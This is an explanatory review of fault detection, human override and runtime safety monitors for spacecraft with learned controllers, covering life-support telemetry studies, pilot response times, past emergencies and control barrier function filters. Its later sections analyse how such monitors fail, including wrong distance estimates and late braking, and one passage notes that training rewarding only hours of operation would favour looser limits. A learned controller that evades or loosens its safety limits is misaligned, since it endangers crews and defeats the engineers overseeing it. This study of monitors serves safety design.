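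Checks for slow drift can be intermittent. The Major Constituent Analyzer also measures carbon dioxide, and in 2023 the only one in operation ran for about 64 days. If a sensor drifts by 0.1 mmHg a month, a monthly comparison with the analyzer would reveal the drift long before the cabin reached the limit, but it would be far too infrequent to catch a sensor that failed overnight.

The independent measurement can also be of a different quantity. In 2023, water twice moved out of a storage tank on the station when the tank's valve should have been closed. The valve's status signal shows only the commanded position, so it couldn't show whether the valve had closed. Changes in the amount of water in the tanks revealed the problem, and a power cycle restored normal operation.

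### Trained models on leaks, station telemetry and a greenhouse

Most experiments with trained models involve faults that are easier to see than a slow drift. Nabity, Mohany and colleagues (2022), in *A Diagnostics Model for Detecting Leak Severity*, passed simulated cabin air with raised carbon dioxide through a zeolite bed, both in normal operation and with a deliberate leak. They used the measurements to train and validate a diagnostic model. The leak was physical, but its cause and location were known, and often neither is known for faults on the station. A model trained on leaks also has no examples of other faults, such as the rising pressure drop that both of the station's removal units showed in 2023, probably because of dust in the beds.

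Nabity and his colleague Gebraeel also worked on *A generative machine learning framework for anomaly response in cyclical processes* (Ibrahim, Eshima and colleagues, 2026). It covers how to respond to a fault, the step after diagnosis, in life-support processes that repeat, such as the alternating zeolite beds. Repetition helps a model because each cycle can be compared with the next, although a fault that grows slightly each cycle may not stand out. The framework is for a deep space habitat, and no such habitat has flown, so it has no operating record.

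Real telemetry from a crewed module is harder to learn from. Moddemann, Steude and colleagues, in *Automated Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis of the Environmental Control System*, used two years of data from Columbus, the European laboratory on the station. Its life-support system alone sends more than 1,000 signals every second. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. If x is the input and x̂ the rebuilt version, the error

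e = x̂ − x

should be small for familiar patterns and large for unfamiliar ones. They left known anomalies out of the training data so that the network would learn only normal behaviour.

The error rose clearly during the longest anomaly in the sample Moddemann and colleagues show, around 17 May. They smoothed the noisy error with a five-minute moving average, which hid many of the short anomalies. A 20-second fault, for example, makes up only one-fifteenth of such an average. The network was also poor at identifying the signals involved, which an engineer needs to know next. They compare the error with the known anomalies on a graph but give no accuracy score, so the result is encouraging but preliminary.

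Another weakness is that they pooled into a single category all combinations of switch positions and commands that occurred less than 0.5 per cent of the time. Over two years, that includes any configuration in use for less than about three and a half days in total. Repairs and emergencies are likely to produce such configurations, which the network can't tell apart.

To diagnose faults, Moddemann and colleagues used a logic program with a map of causes and effects that they drew from the system's documentation. In a test on one simulated ventilation fault, the program traced the problem to two cabin fans, which a life-support expert accepted as a possible explanation. Real causes can be less obvious. In one past incident, someone switched on a spare fan by mistake, and the extra suction pulled loose parts against a protective grid, which clogged it and weakened the airflow.

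In *Towards Explainable Anomaly Detection in Safety-critical Systems*, Iino, Nomoto and colleagues (2024) studied a pump failure in the cooling system of the station's Japanese laboratory. The pump stopped on 26 March 2012 after drawing too much current. They trained models on telemetry from November 2011 to January 2012 to predict the temperature of the pump's inverter, which supplies power to its motor. They then applied the models to the weeks before the failure to look for signs of trouble. Specialists had already found a change in the current from around 1 March, which would have given more than three weeks' notice.

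This is a better test than a simulated fault, but it benefits from hindsight. Iino and colleagues chose the inverter's temperature because specialists had identified the inverter as the probable source of the problem. A monitor in use before the failure would have had to track many other components, with no indication of which one would fail.

*Unraveling Anomalies in Time* (Rewicki, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2024) analyzed data from EDEN ISS, a greenhouse in Antarctica that the German Aerospace Center used to study growing food in space. The data covered 97 sensors throughout 2020, with a reading every five minutes, and nobody knew which faults they contained. The study used two statistical methods, both simpler than neural networks. MDI looked for periods of up to a day in which the spread of readings differed most from the rest of the year. DAMP looked for days whose pattern was least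 like that of any earlier day.

Only 5.3 per cent of the anomalies in single-sensor data were detected by both methods. Rewicki and colleagues see this as a reason to use the two together, because each finds things the other misses. They may be right, but the overlap could also be low because the methods produce different false alarms, and without a list of real faults there is no way to measure how much each explanation contributes. Rewicki and colleagues suspected that at least one group of detections was false. Others looked real, including repeated peaks in carbon dioxide, but they had no evidence that the peaks shared a cause.

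DAMP would also miss the drifting sensor. It subtracts each day's average reading before comparing two days, which removes a constant offset. In the earlier example, either method would find little, because the controller holds the reading steady all year.

### Few failures, changing equipment and late effects

Fault data is scarce throughout this field. *Generating Anomalous Regenerable CO2 Removal System Data* cites the lack of time-dependent training data as its reason for generating some. UC Davis' *NASA Environmental Control and Life Support System* describes a student-built rig called ZeoDe that removes carbon dioxide with degraded zeolite. Fault data is scarce even for satellites, which are far more numerous than space stations. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes their telemetry as noisy, irregular and highly imbalanced, with few anomalies among many normal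 readings. If a fault is present 0.1 per cent of the time, a detector that never raises an alarm is still 99.9 per cent accurate.

Good maintenance worsens the shortage of failure records, because crews replace parts before they fail. The existing records are often incomplete. Moddemann and colleagues found that the Columbus anomaly database lacked accurate start and end times and sometimes left out recurrences. A model trained on such records can learn to treat a fault as normal behaviour.

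Equipment also changes after engineers have collected the data. Balistreri and colleagues compare two water purification beds of the same new type. The second bed processed about 7,000 pounds of water before showing signs of exhaustion, roughly 1,500 pounds more than the first. Engineers had estimated from a ground test that another bed would last about three years, but the bed now on the station has a different configuration from the one tested. They now use water samples flown back to Earth to check whether the bed still works.

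Some effects in one life-support system appear late and in another system. In 2019, the crew installed charcoal filters to keep silicon compounds out of the air and water equipment. In early 2023, engineers asked for new filters because the concentration of one compound in the drinking water had returned to its pre-filter level. A model's training data would not include that signal if the data came only from the air system.

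Delay matters for ordinary control too. For the earlier cabin of 100 cubic metres, where four people add 0.7 mmHg an hour, a steady level of 2.5 mmHg implies a time constant of

2.5 / 0.7 = 3.6 hours

After the controller changes the flow, only about 13 per cent of the eventual effect appears in the first half hour, and reaching 90 per cent takes about eight hours. Reinforcement learning has to link each action to its later reward, but during those eight hours people also change the reading as they wake, exercise and move between modules. If actions are evaluated too early, the policy might keep increasing the flow and then overshoot.

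### False alarms and unnecessary shutdowns

A monitor with many signals will raise false alarms even when each signal rarely leaves its normal range. Iino and colleagues define a signal's usual range as its average plus or minus four standard deviations. If the readings follow a normal distribution, one in about 16,000 falls outside this range by chance. For 1,000 signals, each checked once an hour, that gives

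1,000 × 24 / 16,000 = 1.5

false alarms a day. Widening the range to five standard deviations would reduce this to about one every ten weeks, but a real fault would then have to move the signal 25 per cent further before anyone noticed. Real telemetry shifts with the equipment's operating mode, so the actual number of false alarms could be much higher.

On the station, engineers have sometimes responded to false triggers by changing the limit. In January 2023, the system that moves urine from the toilet to the processor began to detect pressure when nobody was using the toilet. The controller responded as though someone were, and paused its other tasks. The data suggested that a valve was slightly open when it should have been closed. Engineers raised the pressure limit from 0.02 to 0.03 pounds per square inch, and the false detections stopped. Raising the limit did not repair the valve,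 so a larger leak could have triggered the controller again.

Shutting equipment down at every alarm would create new risks, because equipment can fail when it starts, stops or changes mode. The stalled valve ruined its blower during a changeover between beds, and the oxygen generator's low-pressure shutdowns came after it entered standby. The system that removes trace contaminants from the laboratory's air failed during two successive start-ups in 2023, and engineers had to override its automatic sequence to get it running. A learned monitor that ordered needless restarts could therefore wear out healthy equipment or leave it unable to restart.

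When engineers lowered the oxygen generator's pressure limits, they checked that the new values didn't violate any safety rule. Training that rewarded a controller only for hours of operation would also favour looser limits, but wouldn't check them against the safety rules. Engineers would therefore need to set the safety limits outside the trained model. The generator's hydrogen shutdown is a good candidate for a fixed limit, because hydrogen mixed with oxygen can explode and the station has other oxygen supplies to use during a needless shutdown.

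## Experiments and accidents that show what people can correct in time

When no automatic limit catches a controller's mistake, the last protection is a person who notices it and steps in. That works only if

time to notice + diagnose + decide + act < time to hazard

In some emergencies, people can act without diagnosing the fault. For example, a pilot can back away from a docking target without knowing which sensor has failed. But total response time varies from person to person and from day to day, so the average is a poor basis for a safety claim.

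Response times usually have a long tail of slow responses, which engineers often describe with a lognormal distribution, where the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. If the median is m and the standard deviation of the logarithms is s, the share of people who respond within t seconds is

P(T ≤ t) = Φ(ln(t/m)/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses an illustrative median of 8 seconds and an s of 0.5.

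| Time available | Share who respond in time |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.002% |
| 5 seconds | 17% |
| 9 seconds | 59% |
| 19 seconds | 96% |
| 20 seconds | 97% |

In the earlier examples, the lander had 1 second to spare and the docking craft had 19. If the docking display looks normal for the first 10 seconds of the error, only 9 seconds remain, and the share of people who respond in time drops from 96 to 59 per cent. To give 999 people in 1,000 enough time, a designer would have to allow almost 38 seconds, nearly five times the median response time. This figure is optimistic because the formula assumes that everyone responds eventually.

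### Approval, supervision and advance limits

A person can oversee a controller by approving each action before it happens. *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch*, an October 2026 opinion article in Eurasia Review, describes how a generative AI system on Earth proposed waypoints for the Perseverance rover on Mars, and engineers checked them in a digital twin, a detailed computer model, before sending them. This suits a rover, which can stand still while people think, but a lander would keep falling for the full human response time on every command.

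Under supervision with override, the controller acts on its own while a person watches, ready to take over. The person needs to step in only when the controller makes a mistake, but has to notice the mistake first. In one variant, the controller announces what it is about to do and proceeds unless someone vetoes it.

People can also set limits in advance and let the controller act freely within them. Perseverance's AEGIS software chose rocks to study under scientific objectives that the mission team had specified. Advance limits are the only form of oversight from Earth that still works when the radio link is down. The crewed Artemis II mission lost contact for about 40 minutes behind the Moon in April 2026, and again during re-entry. According to the article, the return of contact also carries a risk, because a command that was correct when someone sent it may be wrong for the spacecraft's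 new position or configuration.

Limits set in advance can fail in situations their designers did not foresee. People set HAKUTO-R's limit on altitude disagreement without time pressure, yet it made the lander reject readings from a working altimeter. Supervision is most useful in unforeseen situations like this one, which are also the hardest for a supervisor to recognise.

### Noticing a fault during a lunar landing

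Marquez and Ramirez, in *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, tested ten instrument-rated pilots in a large motion simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Each pilot made 32 test descents, half with an autopilot and half by hand, and reported any fault they noticed. Faults, either a thruster stuck on or a noisy radar, occurred in a quarter of the descents for five pilots and in three-quarters for the other five. A report counted as a hit only if the pilot diagnosed the fault correctly.

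| Control | Descents with a fault | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 25% | 83% | 12% |
| Autopilot | 75% | 93% | 13% |
| Manual | 25% | 78% | 26% |
| Manual | 75% | 92% | 15% |

Faults began 45 to 60 seconds into the descent. Autopilot descents lasted 80 seconds, so pilots had 20 to 35 seconds to respond. The pilots had practised recognising both faults and knew that faults would occur, but with the autopilot on, those who saw faults less often still missed or misdiagnosed about one in six.

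To separate skill from willingness to report, Marquez and Ramirez used a measure of sensitivity,

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

where Z converts a percentage into its position on the bell curve. A pilot who reports a fault on every descent gets every hit but also every false alarm, and so gains no sensitivity. Pilots who saw more faults had significantly higher sensitivity, though only just (p = 0.048). The difference between autopilot and manual flight was not significant, but a sample of ten pilots could easily miss a real one.

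These hit rates are probably higher than a real crew would achieve, because far fewer than one in four real landings would have a fault. The experiment also put every fault in the vehicle and kept the automation reliable, so it didn't measure how well pilots would detect errors that a learned controller makes with high confidence.

In a doctoral thesis at MIT, Kaderka (2014) studied how quickly pilots detect faults. Fourteen experienced pilots flew a lunar landing simulator and watched for a stuck thruster, a noisy guidance display or a fuel leak. Detection time depended on the type of fault and on how many axes the pilot was controlling by hand. It didn't depend on whether the simulator moved, even for faults that the pilots could feel.

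In a second experiment, Kaderka tracked the eyes of 12 pilots. They looked longer at the relevant instruments before reporting a fault, which suggests that they first noticed a conflict with what they expected and then kept watching to confirm it. This check guards against false alarms but takes time. After taking manual control, pilots paid more attention to the instruments they needed for flying but didn't detect faults on them any faster.

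### The time spent on diagnosis

A single failure on the Space Shuttle could set off a cascade of alarms in other equipment, and the crew had to work out which one came first. *Evaluating Fault Management Operations Concepts for Next-Generation Spacecraft* (Hayashi, Ravinder and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier study in which crews from NASA's astronaut office handled simulated faults during ascent and re-entry. In the busiest scenarios, with several independent faults close together, crews failed to recognise 30 per cent of the faults with the existing displays and 10 per cent with redesigned ones. The slowest quarter of diagnoses took almost two minutes on average with the old displays and 76 seconds with the new ones.

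Hayashi and colleagues then tested two designs for Orion with eight trained participants. One left most of the diagnosis to the operator, while the other diagnosed the fault automatically and opened the matching checklist. Automatic diagnosis saved about 19 seconds, and opening the checklist saved another 20. The checklist feature required far less new software than automatic diagnosis because it only linked two existing databases. Participants also made fewer mistakes with the automated design and noticed more of the colour changes on their main flight display.

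The 39 seconds saved are about twice the time available in the docking example, so a docking crew doesn't have time to find the cause of a fault before responding. The crew needs a response that is safe for many causes, such as retreating from the target, and can diagnose the fault afterwards.

*Fault management during dynamic spacecraft flight* reports that airline pilots in a partial shuttle simulator had steadily higher error rates from the early stages of handling a fault to the late ones. Hayashi and colleagues describe another simulator study in which several participants dealt with a helium leak but never reached the final step of the procedure, which was printed far from the others, even though their training had emphasised that step. Dennehy warns that more complex flight software can also make it harder to know exactly what to do when a mission goes wrong.

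### Taking the controls

In a master's thesis at MIT, Hainley (2011) had thirteen people with flight simulator experience each fly 24 lunar approaches that began on autopilot and switched to one of three manual modes. During the approach, they called out altitude, fuel and location, and responded to a separate signal. After the switch, they responded to the signal more slowly and their callouts became less accurate. All the participants rated the workload highest during the transition. The handovers were planned and the vehicle had no faults, so an unexpected handover during a fault would probably be harder.

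Practice improves manual control, but it is unclear how much of that skill would survive months without use. Du, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness in Manual and Automation-Aided Rendezvous and Docking*, compared 15 novices with 12 experts, including four astronauts, in a Chinese docking simulator. Each approach began 120 metres from the target and took about seven minutes. When automation controlled the craft's orientation, novices docked much more accurately. The experts' accuracy tended to fall slightly, but not significantly. They had at least 300 hours of manual training and no experience of the automated mode, so unfamiliarity could explain the fall.

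Pilots don't necessarily choose landing sites better than automation does, either. *Examination of Human Performance during Lunar Landing* (Chua, Feigh and Braun, 2010) extrapolated from experimental data and found that pilots matched or beat an automated system in 18 per cent of the relevant cases, while using more fuel. Neither of these studies measured how long people take to recover from a fault.

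Spaceflight may also slow a pilot's movements more than their thinking. *Long-duration spaceflight adversely affects post-landing operator proficiency* (2019) reviews earlier tests in which simple reaction times did not worsen in flight or after landing, but people moved more slowly in weightlessness. In one long mission, performance at tracking a target while doing a memory task was worse than normal for the first two weeks of the flight and for a week after it. A crew landing on Mars would have to fly while their bodies were readjusting to gravity.

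McDonnell, Weiss and colleagues describe a test of this problem in *Supervisory Control with Dual Tasking in Post G-Transition Vehicle Landings*. Astronauts returning from space will supervise simulated lunar landings on a tablet, starting at an altitude of 1,200 metres. They must choose a new landing site if the one picked by guidance is more than 25 metres from the planned site or if there are hazards on the ground. They must also keep four gauges within limits during the task. The data would fill a gap, since researchers have rarely studied how crews use computers during real spaceflight, according to NASA's *Risk of Inadequate Human-Computer Interaction*.

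### Watching a system that is usually right

People who supervise reliable automation tend to check it less, a habit called complacency. They can also lose track of what the system is doing, which leaves them less prepared when they take over. Marquez and Ramirez cite a 1982 study by Kessel and Wickens, in which people monitoring a system under automatic control detected changes in its behaviour more slowly than people controlling it by hand.

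A controller can make this worse by hiding the fault. Marquez and Ramirez mention an airliner that crashed near Detroit in 1997 with ice on its wings. It had been flying on autopilot, and they suggest that pilots flying by hand might have felt the change in handling earlier. In the carbon dioxide example, the controller similarly hid the sensor's drift by holding the display at its target.

Automation bias is the related tendency to follow a computer's advice without checking it properly. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews experiments with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An automated aid diagnosed faults and suggested repairs, and participants could check its diagnosis against the system's own readings. When the diagnosis was wrong, between 21 and 75 per cent followed it, depending on the study.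 Most of those who did had not checked all the readings needed to verify it. The tendency was stronger among people who had never seen the aid fail.

Manzey and colleagues then tested 56 engineering students on the same kind of simulator. One aid only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the right actions, and the most automated one carried out the repair once the student approved it. All three improved performance while the aids were working. All three groups were prone to complacency and automation bias, but only students with the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual control. In a second experiment, a failure of the aid affected people's behaviour more than a run of good advice did. Some participants looked at readings that contradicted the aid but didn't take them in.

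Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002), in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, had reported nearly the opposite about manual recovery. In their cabin-air simulation, the aid failed completely in 10 per cent of trials. When it did, fault-finding slowed more for people whose aid had only given advice than for those whose aid had also carried out repairs, subject to their approval or veto. The second group had used its spare time to study the faults. Manzey and colleagues caution that differences in time pressure between the groups, as well as practice effects, complicate the comparison. The results at least suggest that freeing up a supervisor's time helps only if the supervisor uses it to understand the system.

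In a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, described by Manzey and colleagues, pilots used aids to handle ice on the wings or tail. Compared with having no aid, pilots made better decisions when the advice was correct and worse ones when it was wrong, especially if the aid recommended actions as well as identifying the ice. They followed wrong advice even when the aircraft's motion contradicted it. Astronauts in a coasting spacecraft would have fewer such physical cues, so the size of the effect may differ for them.

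Driving research has looked more directly at errors that trigger no alarm. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020) classifies each failure by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing, which is close to time to hazard. But drivers can see the road and already know how to correct their steering, while a spacecraft crew may have only instruments and may never have used the correct response outside a simulator.

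### Four emergencies

Real emergencies test every step from noticing a problem to acting on it. A different step limited the response in each of these four, none of which involved a learned controller.

| Case | How fast danger developed | Main obstacle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 8, 1966 | Over minutes, ending in about one turn a second | Diagnosis | Crew recovered |
| Soyuz 11, 1971 | Most cabin pressure lost within about two minutes | Time to act | Three deaths |
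| Nauka, 2021 | Slow rotation over tens of minutes | Access to the controls | Station recovered |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Repeated nose-down commands of about 9 seconds | Diagnosis and action | 346 deaths |

**Gemini 8.** Neil Armstrong and David Scott had been docked to an uncrewed Agena vehicle for about 27 minutes when the joined craft began to roll. They were out of radio contact and suspected the Agena, so they switched off its control system. The cause was a thruster on their own capsule that was stuck firing. Undocking made the problem worse because the thruster now had much less mass to turn. The spin reached about one revolution a second. Armstrong shut down the main thrusters and stopped the spin with a separate set meant for re-entry. Mission rules then required an early return.

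The crew's first diagnosis was wrong, and acting on it increased the danger. They survived because they had time for a second attempt and a set of thrusters that did not share the fault. A crew that could only approve or reject the computer's next action might have had neither the time nor the use of those thrusters.

A valve on Soyuz 11 opened when the capsule separated from its other modules before re-entry, and the cabin's air escaped into space. If the cabin lost 95 per cent of its pressure exponentially over two minutes, the pressure halved about every 28 seconds. The three cosmonauts had no pressure suits. They appear to have tried to close the valve by hand, but they lost consciousness before they could finish. The capsule landed automatically with its crew dead. Even instant recognition might not have saved them, because closing the valve took too long. Soyuz crews have since worn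 pressure suits for launch and landing, which removes most of the need for a fast response.

On 29 July 2021, about three hours after the Russian module Nauka docked with the International Space Station, its thrusters began firing and turned the station. Vladimir Solovyov, flight director for the station's Russian segment, blamed a brief software failure that had triggered a command for the module to withdraw. NASA first reported a turn of about 45 degrees, but its flight director, Zebulon Scoville, later put the total at around 540 degrees.

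People noticed the problem quickly, but they couldn't switch off Nauka's thrusters until the station next passed over a Russian ground station, more than an hour later. Flight controllers used thrusters elsewhere on the station to oppose the motion until Nauka's stopped firing. They had time to do this because the station turned slowly, at no more than about half a degree a second. Even a correct diagnosis wouldn't help if controllers had the same gap in access to a docking craft 19 seconds from disaster.

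On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS was meant to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were close to stalling. In each of two crashes, a single faulty sensor triggered it repeatedly. Each activation could move the horizontal stabiliser for about 9 seconds, and the software could act again 5 seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it.

The US House Transportation Committee's 2020 investigation found that certification had relied on guidance that pilots would respond within 4 seconds, although in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Under the illustrative distribution above, only 8 per cent of people would respond within 4 seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board noted in 2019 that Boeing's tests of unintended MCAS activation had not included the other alarms that a failed sensor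 would cause. Those alarms made diagnosis harder.

The day before the first crash, a different crew on the same aircraft switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely, so the override could work. In the second crash, the pilots also switched off the motor, but at high speed they couldn't turn the stabiliser by hand, and MCAS acted again after they restored power. The exact times don't transfer to spacecraft, which have different controls and whose crews train for years on one vehicle. But a spacecraft developer could easily make the same mistake in a safety argument by testing responses to a single fault in isolation, then assuming that crews would respond just as fast to a learned controller's error amid a dozen alarms.

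### What NASA requires

NASA's current human-rating standard, *Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (2023), requires that crews be able to manually override higher-level software and automation, including automatic aborts and mode changes, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. It also requires that crews be able to manually control their spacecraft's flight path and attitude. The only exception is during ascent through the Earth's atmosphere, when the structure or heat protection has too little margin for manual control to be worthwhile.

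The override rule sets no response time, so a lander with 1 second of margin could have a manual mode that meets the rule but no pilot could use in time. The exception may apply there, because Hainley's results suggest that performance drops just after a handover. But leaving out the override doesn't remove the hazard, so an automatic safeguard would have to deal with it.

NASA's software handbook partly fills this gap by calling for an analysis of how soon each failure takes effect and documentation of the measures that control it, including crew override. The sensible next step is to compare those times with the flight crew's measured response times to realistic combinations of alarms.

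The standard also contains the rules mentioned earlier on operating without Earth and on remote control. NASA's note on remote control doesn't require continuous communication, so a gap in coverage like Nauka's is acceptable as long as the spacecraft or its crew can manage without help during it.

A manual override helps only if the crew has a source of information independent of the learned controller, as well as a separate switch. If their display shows the controller's own faulty estimate, it would mislead a pilot just as a faulty estimate misled DART's collision avoidance system.

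### When an override makes a flight safer

The case for an override is strongest for faults that nobody foresaw. Gemini 8's designers had not written a procedure for the exact sequence of events the crew faced, but the crew could combine what they knew about the vehicle in a new way. Tests of a learned controller cannot cover every situation either. The 737 MAX crew who landed safely had stopped a system that was working as designed, but on false data.

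The case against relying on people includes mistaken intervention as well as slow responses. Suppose a serious fault occurs with probability p and always destroys the vehicle unless the crew correct it, which they do with probability h. On a healthy flight, they take over by mistake with probability f, and such a takeover destroys the vehicle with probability d. An override then prevents more losses than it causes if

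p·h > (1 − p)·f·d

Marquez and Ramirez's pilots provide rough values for h and f. With the autopilot on and faults in a quarter of descents, they detected 83 per cent of faults and raised false alarms in 12 per cent of fault-free descents. If every hit led to a rescue and every false alarm to a takeover, the override would be worthwhile at that fault rate whatever the value of d. But if only one landing in 1,000 had a fault, more than 99 per cent of takeovers would be mistaken, and the override would be worthwhile only if fewer than about 0.7 per cent of those mistaken takeovers destroyed the vehicle.

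Real pilots would probably become more reluctant to take over if faults were that rare, which would reduce both h and f. Training them to trust the automation more would have the same effect, so it is not enough by itself. Making faults easier to distinguish from normal flight is better. Marquez and Ramirez cite evidence that people detect failures better if they regularly take manual control, and suggest inserting artificial failures during quiet periods to keep them alert.

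Designers can also reduce d by giving the crew a mild response to use first. In a docking approach, a pilot who suspects an error could order a retreat along a clear path. If the alarm was false, the retreat would waste fuel and time but would not destroy the vehicle. The order would have to reach thrusters that the learned controller could not command, and the pilot would still have to give it within 19 seconds. During the last seconds of a landing, the crew may have no mild response left, because the lander may not have enough fuel and engine power to stop its descent.

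## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers in theory and test

In the last seconds of a landing or docking, only an automatic system can correct a bad command in time. Fighter jets already carry such a system, called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 hard over Arizona, and the jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. As his instructor radioed a third order to recover, the system rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the rescue to introduce runtime assurance. The system worked without information about why the pilot had stopped flying, so the same approach could supervise a neural network.

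The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering and operations, credits to Sha (2001). A monitor sits between the main controller and the vehicle. At each step, it predicts where the main controller's command would take the vehicle. If the fallback controller could still keep the vehicle safe from there, the monitor passes the command. If not, it switches to the fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback only has to keep the vehicle safe, not do the main controller's job. Its method must be simple enough for engineers to verify.

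A monitor can also adjust a command instead of replacing it. If the main controller requests u*, this kind of monitor, called a filter, issues

the safe command u that makes ‖u − u*‖ smallest

A filter leaves a safe request unchanged and alters an unsafe one only as much as safety requires. Both designs suit learned controllers because engineers can retrain the network without verifying the monitor again. However, Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a monitor.

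### Safe sets and a docking calculation

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule now, from the smaller safe set, which contains the states from which a controller can keep the system within the rules. In their example, a car 2 feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles an hour is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it can't stop in time. The safe set depends on the fallback, so better brakes would make it larger.

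Suppose a spacecraft is at distance d from its target and closing at speed v, and its thrusters can slow it by at most a. It needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Define

h = 2ad − v²

The craft can stop in time whenever h is zero or more, so those states form the safe set. With a = 0.05 metres per second squared and d = 20 metres, the highest safe speed is about 1.41 metres per second.

Let u be the commanded acceleration towards the target, so that a negative value means braking. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, which gives

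dh/dt = −2av − 2vu = −2v(a + u)

When h is zero, it will fall below zero unless u is −a or less, which means full braking. A monitor could wait until then to act. A control barrier function allows a more gradual response. It is a function, such as h, for which the vehicle can always find a command that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. For the docking craft, the condition becomes

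u ≤ αh/(2v) − a

Full braking always satisfies this limit inside the safe set. The table uses a distance of 20 metres and an α of 0.1 per second.

| Closing speed, m/s | h | Greatest acceleration allowed, m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.125 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.56 | −0.027 |
| 1.41 | 0 | −0.05 |

At 0.5 metres a second, the limit exceeds what the thrusters can deliver, so the filter changes nothing. At 1 metre a second, the craft may hold its speed but not increase it, and above that it must brake. A switching monitor would let the craft accelerate almost to 1.41 metres a second and then brake fully.

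This rule would bring the craft to rest just as it touched the target, with no speed left to engage the docking mechanism. Adding the square of the planned contact speed to h solves that. In Hinkel's plan, the contact speed is 0.075 metres a second.

A wrong distance is a more serious problem. If the estimate is 20 metres but the true distance is 15, the monitor still accepts 1.41 metres a second. Full braking from that speed ends in contact at

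√(2 − 2 × 0.05 × 15) = 0.71 metres a second

which is more than nine times Hinkel's planned speed. The monitor's own value of h stays at zero throughout the braking, so it gives no sign of trouble.

Late braking has a similar effect. If the distance is correct but the brakes start one second late, a coasting craft travels another 1.41 metres and makes contact at 0.38 metres a second. If a faulty controller accelerates the craft at 0.05 metres per second squared during that second, the craft makes contact at 0.54 metres a second, or at 0.89 if the 5-metre error is also present. To allow for the delay and acceleration without the distance error, the monitor would have to lower the speed limit at 20 metres to 1.32 metres a second.

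### Four monitors on one simulated approach

A group centred on the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) has published much of the work on monitors for spacecraft. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, simulated a 12-kilogram craft that started 9.85 kilometres from its target. The main controller was conventional and deliberately aggressive, with no regard for speed limits. The monitors had to keep the speed on each axis below 10 metres a second and the total speed below

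0.2 + 0.0041d

metres a second, where d is the distance in metres.

They tested a switching monitor and a filter, each in two versions. The explicit version used a formula for the safe set, like h above. The implicit version simulated the fallback from the current state and checked whether it would stay within the limits. The implicit version takes more computation but doesn't need a formula, which can be hard to find for a complicated vehicle.

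| Monitor | Behaviour in simulation | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | Held the craft at the limit | 1.0 |
| Explicit filter | Slowed the craft before it reached the limit | 3.3 |
| Implicit switching | Switched rapidly back and forth | 11.3 |
| Implicit filter | Looked the same as the explicit filter | 13.3 |

All four kept the craft within its limits. The rapid switching, or chattering, happens because the fallback moves the craft back inside the safe set, the monitor returns control to the main controller, and the main controller immediately pushes the craft out again. On a real vehicle, this could wear out thruster valves. Dunlap and colleagues recommend explicit monitors where engineers can define the safe set, and filters where the computer is fast enough.

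The implicit monitors checked only the next 5 seconds. The craft's thrusters can change its speed by about 0.4 metres a second in that time, and stopping from 10 metres a second takes two minutes, so a 5-second check can't confirm that the fallback will complete its manoeuvre.

The proof for the explicit monitors also appears to contain a units mistake. The distance-dependent limit requires the thrusters to provide 0.286 metres per second squared at 10 kilometres, the longest range considered. Dunlap and colleagues compare this acceleration with a thrust of 1 newton, but 1 newton accelerates a 12-kilogram craft at only 0.083 metres per second squared. At that acceleration, the thrusters can meet the requirement only out to about 2.9 kilometres. The separate limit of 10 metres per second probably protects the craft further out, because a craft moving along one axis reaches that limit first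 beyond 2.4 kilometres. But the printed proof doesn't establish this.

### Drones in a cage and timings on flight processors

The group then tested a trained policy and a filter on small drones. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) flew the drones in a netted room to imitate a spacecraft circling and inspecting a target. One of the filter's rules used the same stopping-distance calculation as the docking example, with contact defined as a distance of 10 metres between the centres of the two craft.

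In some tests the policy and the filter received simulated positions, and the drone followed the resulting path. The filter often intervened to enforce the speed limits. This reduced fuel use by the equivalent of 10 metres per second of speed change, but the craft did not inspect every point on the target. The team had not enforced the safety rules while training the policy, so this is a fair example of a filter restraining a network that had not learned them.

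In another test, a conventional controller tried to drive the craft into the target. The filter kept the simulated craft outside 10 metres, but the real drone strayed across the boundary. The filter couldn't prevent this because it didn't receive the drone's position. When Dunlap and colleagues repeated the test using measured positions, both the simulated craft and the drone crossed the boundary. The craft then settled close to 10 metres instead of continuing to the centre, because the filter pushes h back towards zero when it becomes negative. This correction is useful for a speed limit, but it comes too late for a contact distance because the two spacecraft have already collided.

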